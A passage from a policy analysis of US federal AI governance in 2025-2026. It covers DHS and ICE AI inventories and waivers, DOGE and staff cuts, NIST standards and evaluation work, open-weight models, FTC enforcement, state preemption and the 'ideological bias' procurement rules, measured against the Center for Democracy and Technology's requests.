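### Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) matters most here because it uses AI to identify, find and detain people. DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact in its January 2026 inventory, and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

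Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that checks faces and fingerprints against government records, since May 2025. DHS labeled the app high-impact, but by January ICE had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plans and had no fail-safe or appeal process for it. DHS exempted ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help officers find people, on the grounds that it produces only addresses. An officer decides whether to act, but a wrong address could still send officers to the wrong home.

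DHS posted its overdue update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a mixed result:

- DHS generally filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses.
- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published.
- ICE moved a license plate tool back to the pilot stage, which can exempt it from the minimum practices, although the tool had been operational since September 2025.
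- ICE retired "Hurricane Score", which had rated since 2019 how likely noncitizens were to abscond, and a résumé screener it had introduced in January.

The deadline may have contributed to the two retirements, but agencies also drop tools that don't work. Tom Bowman, a CDT lawyer, credited DHS for revising the list at all. He said of the downgraded travel tool that the agency had "done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it".

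Auditors have reached different conclusions about DHS because they asked different questions. GAO found in February that the department's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). EconoTimes also reports that an earlier inspector general's audit had found 66 uses that DHS left off its public list without formal justification. Even entries that contain the required information can lack detail. In answer to the question about monitoring Mobile Fortify for civil rights harms, ICE now states that its protocols are sufficient, but gives no results or error rate.

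Levinson-Waldman and Stafford judged in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal standards. Part of the problem is the federal guidance itself. In March, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called on OMB to fix the guidance's privacy gaps.

DHS then loosened its own rules. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported that the department's new directive, in force since September 2026, lets the Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in it, including its prohibitions, one of which covers improper large-scale surveillance. Bowman argued that a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule, and objected that a waiver needs no review by the privacy or civil rights offices and never expires.

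Waivers must be consistent with law and governmentwide policy, so the officer cannot use the directive to avoid M-25-21's requirements. But M-25-21 does not ban mass surveillance. OMB's rules on reporting and renewing waivers probably do not protect limits that DHS set itself.

### DOGE and staff cuts

CDT had asked the administration to explain, in the Action Plan and elsewhere, how DOGE was using AI. The Plan's recommendations do not mention DOGE. M-25-21 covers AI used on behalf of agencies, and OMB presumes that AI for firing federal employees is high-impact. On paper, then, the reported software for automating dismissals would have needed safeguards if agencies had relied on its output. But agencies had a year to comply, and Elon Musk led DOGE for only its first four months. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* called DOGE's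 current status unclear and suggested that DOGE's work may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI.

In its April 2026 one-year retrospective on M-25-21, CDT (2026) found "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". It blamed unclear requirements and ideological pressures, and noted that agencies were adopting AI quickly, often with fewer resources.

Resource cuts are a particular problem for safeguards that depend on people. Will (October 2026) reported that an IT official at the Agriculture Department considered keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts. OPM's case for exempting hiring tools depends on someone having time to check the data and reasoning behind each recommendation. If the remaining staff can only click "approve", the AI's output is the principal basis for the decision, and by OPM's own logic the safeguards should apply.

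## How did CDT's requests on standards, open models and private companies fare?

CDT asked for less from private companies than from federal agencies. It proposed voluntary standards, support for open models, and enforcement of existing rules, but no new law or regulator. The White House agreed with nearly everything CDT wanted on open models. On standards, CDT and the White House agreed about measurement but not about which harms the guidance should cover. They wanted roughly opposite things on enforcement.

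### Standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cannot regulate companies, but it influences them through voluntary guidance, especially its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including validity, security, privacy and fairness.

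CDT wanted the Action Plan to direct NIST to keep building on this work. Mainly, it wanted NIST to balance attention to chemical, biological and radiological weapons risks with attention to harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, and products that don't work. CDT also complained that civil society groups are "too often crowded out" of writing standards.

CDT's most technical request was for NIST to help people judge whether a measurement is valid and reliable, partly because small businesses often need outside expertise to assess AI products. Fairness, for example, has no natural unit, and two reasonable measures of it can produce opposite results for the same system. The invented system that recommended cutting Ruth's benefits could recommend cuts for equal shares of people with physical and psychiatric disabilities, which looks fair. But among people who qualify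 for full payment, it could wrongly recommend cuts three times as often for those with psychiatric disabilities.

The administration mostly agreed with CDT about measurement. The AI Action Plan recommended developing the science of evaluating models, investing in places to test them, and bringing agencies and researchers together at least twice a year. NIST would also lead efforts on national standards in fields such as healthcare and energy. Over time, regulators would explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

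But the administration also told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from the framework. The effect depends on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction. Much of the diversity language in version 1.0 is about the staff who manage AI risks, and NIST could delete it while keeping fairness as a quality to measure. Discrimination is not on the list. But if NIST reads the instruction broadly, it could cut much of the framework's material on unequal results, one of the present harms CDT wanted the framework to cover.

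NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still lists version 1.0 as under revision, but in April 2026 NIST outlined a companion guide for operators of critical infrastructure.

Its work on evaluation has produced more. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that grades models on data its developers cannot get elsewhere, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. In November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which Trump ordered agencies in September to use in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains.)

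NIST also held a workshop in May 2026, attended by more than 400 people, on what to do when AI systems fail or come under attack. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) cites a federal directive as the motivation for the resulting report and links to the Action Plan. None of these projects focuses mainly on discrimination. The incident work comes closest to the present harms CDT raised, because it covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks.

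### Open models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. CDT calls these "open models" and devoted about four of its 15 pages to them and the related question of research computing.

CDT argued that open models let startups and academics build on advanced AI without training it themselves, let businesses adapt models to their own needs, and let researchers study how models work internally. It also argued that if most services rely on a few closed models, a few companies decide what knowledge and expression the technology allows.

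In support of open models, CDT cited the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose inventors published their research openly. That is a good argument for open science, but researchers can publish a design without releasing a trained model. CDT's examples of research on AI's internal workings and on watermarking AI-written text were more relevant, as was its point that companies such as Dell and Wells Fargo had begun to use open models.

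CDT opposed restrictions on exporting open models because a developer cannot put a model online for Americans alone, so an export ban would in practice ban release. It argued that the evidence did not justify restrictions "at this time", and that they would let foreign competitors take over the field. Its main example was R1, an open model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had recently released. If American developers had to stop releasing open models, CDT argued, companies around the world would build on Chinese ones, which may repeat government talking points or contain hidden backdoors.

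CDT wanted the government to start building ways to monitor open models' capabilities, decide what information developers should share, and fund better tests, so that officials could tell whether restrictions had become necessary. It did not claim that open models are safe. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so monitoring helps most before release, but CDT did not say whether developers should have to delay release until the results were in.

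The Plan's section on open models closely resembles CDT's. The U.S. federal government praised the value of open models to startups, businesses with sensitive data, and academic research. It warned that open models could become global standards and said the country needs leading ones "founded on American values". It left developers to decide whether to release a model. Under the Plan, the Commerce Department would encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

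The section contains no equivalent of CDT's request for monitoring. The administration wanted evaluations of frontier models' national security risks, which could cover open models. In June 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity that seeks access to models a month before publication. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Early access would address the timing problem, though the order is not specific to open models.

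### Who gets the credit?

CDT probably deserves little credit for this agreement. It was one of thousands of respondents, and others made the same case. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing open models, also argued for openness in its response.

The view was common well before the request for comments, as CDT's footnotes show. A bipartisan House task force had endorsed openness in AI. In 2024, under Biden, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. CDT also cited a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation.

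In a footnote, CDT cited Dean Ball, a policy writer, on both the need for American open models and monitoring their risks. Ball then joined OSTP and became the Plan's main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. This weakens any claim that CDT influenced the Plan on open models, because CDT may have been repeating views the drafter already held. Its comments could still have helped by showing that a civil liberties group agreed, but there is no evidence that they changed the text.

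### The research resource

Training and studying large models takes more computing power than most universities can afford. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give researchers shared access to computers, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was still running it as a pilot when CDT asked the administration to prioritize implementing it fully, again citing bipartisan support in Congress.

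The administration agreed to a more frugal version. It wanted technology companies to contribute more to the pilot, and NSF to prepare for a "lean and sustainable" permanent operation. It also hoped to create a financial market for computing power, so that startups could buy small amounts without signing long contracts.

NSF followed up in 2025 by inviting proposals for a center to run the resource. That August, NSF and the chipmaker Nvidia also committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab, to build fully open models for science. These steps are progress on both of CDT's requests, though an operations center can only distribute computing power that others fund.

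### Companies and their regulators

CDT wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, against companies that sell AI unfit for its purpose or lie about what it can do. It wanted other regulators to issue guidance for their own sectors, update their rules, and enforce them when a company's use of AI breaks them. A bank regulator, for example, would handle AI in lending. CDT took this approach from M-21-06, Trump's first-term guidance on regulating private AI.

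The administration's starting concern was that regulators were doing too much. It ordered a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden to make sure none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The review also covered final orders and settlements, which the FTC would seek to change or cancel where appropriate. OSTP would ask the public which federal rules hinder AI, and OMB would work with agencies to revise or repeal them.

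In *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, saw "deregulation at all costs" in the plan. The effect depends on what counts as an undue burden, which the administration did not define. A settlement that stops a company from lying about its product burdens that company but helps honest competitors.

In September 2025, OSTP asked the public about rules that hinder AI. In December, the FTC canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, citing the Action Plan. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews with little input, and the order had barred it from offering a review-writing service. The FTC's new leadership had opposed the case from the start.

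This was a retreat, but not quite from what CDT had requested. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving other people the means to deceive, while CDT's request was about sellers who deceive their own customers. The FTC kept pursuing some of those sellers. In August 2025, a month after the Plan, it finalized an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text. One case of each kind is too few to show how often the FTC now acts, but the Plan evidently did not end enforcement against false claims about AI.

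### Pressure on the states

CDT's submission did not discuss whether the federal government should override state AI laws. It mentioned states only to note that many had adopted safeguards for their own agencies.

Three weeks before the Plan appeared, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Under the Plan, agencies that give out AI-related money would instead consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if its rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work. The administration added that it should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that are not unduly restrictive.

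The Action Plan did not say how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports pointed out in Iyer's (2025) collection of responses, *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, that states could not know which laws or funds were at risk. That uncertainty could discourage a legislature even if no agency withheld funds. Companies had a reason to want relief because following many different state laws is expensive. OpenAI had asked for protection from state AI bills in its own response to the request for comments.

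Republicans in Congress tried again that November to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump went further than the Plan with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify onerous laws and make states that have them ineligible for some broadband money.

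Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the pressure, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A president can offer or withhold some money and go to court, but overriding state laws in general takes an act of Congress.

A bipartisan House draft released in June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It is narrower than the moratorium the Senate rejected. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes it as barring state laws "targeting the development of AI models" while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, so a state law about how employers use AI in hiring would probably survive. The dispute continued in late November, when the privacy group EPIC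 maintained that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### "Ideological bias"

Under the administration's other addition, agencies would contract with developers of frontier language models only if the developers ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

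Trump signed an order to this effect on the day the Plan came out. Tech Policy Press' *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends* opens with his remark that the order would ban AI "infused with partisan bias or ideological agendas such as critical race theory". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025) lists the order among the administration's achievements.

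CDT had used "bias" to mean discrimination against legally protected groups, not political slant. A model could meet Trump's requirement by giving neutral answers about politics and still wrongly recommend cutting benefits for people with depression.

Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Iyer in a statement that the Constitution lets the government choose which services it buys, but not use that power to punish a company for offering other customers a model whose ideas officials dislike. That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a developer that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to keep a separate version for the government.

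OMB carried out the order in December 2025 with memo M-26-04. Agencies must write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into new contracts for language models, and had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. OMB relied heavily on disclosure, requiring vendors to supply documents such as their acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and limits, and to give users a way to report bad outputs. Although CDT disliked the rule, it may provide a little of the transparency CDT wanted, because agencies could use these documents to look for the problems that worried CDT.

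### Reactions to the Plan

Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, called the Plan "a missed opportunity" the day it came out, according to Iyer. He accused the administration of promoting AI while largely ignoring how it could harm people. He objected to the pressure on states and the changes to NIST's framework, and warned the government against becoming "a Ministry of AI Truth". He also praised the Plan for its support for open models and evaluations, and its greater attention to the security of AI systems.

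That is less hostile than some other groups' responses. More than 90 organizations, including labor unions and consumer groups, launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the release, according to AI Now Institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*. They called the administration's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry". Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* was also critical, but shared Jain's approval of the work on evaluations.

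Industry groups praised parts of the Plan that CDT criticized. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association, contrasted the Plan with Biden's attempt to "command and control" a young industry, and argued that Europe has no serious technology sector because it is so eager to regulate. Linda Moore of TechNet, which represents technology executives, welcomed the removal of regulatory barriers and the investment in workers and infrastructure. These groups argue that American companies will build and sell more AI if the government helps with energy, skills and exports and otherwise leaves them alone.

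Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, made a more interesting argument because she began, like CDT, with the question of public support. She thought Americans would back the push for AI if they could see benefits from it, such as lower energy bills, better healthcare and more efficient public services. CDT expected trust to come from safeguards instead. Both could be right, since someone may welcome a faster benefits office and still want to appeal its mistakes.

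Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported the Plan but wanted Congress to act, because a future administration could easily undo many of the president's measures. OMB had just made a similar reversal by replacing M-24-10 barely a year after issuing it.
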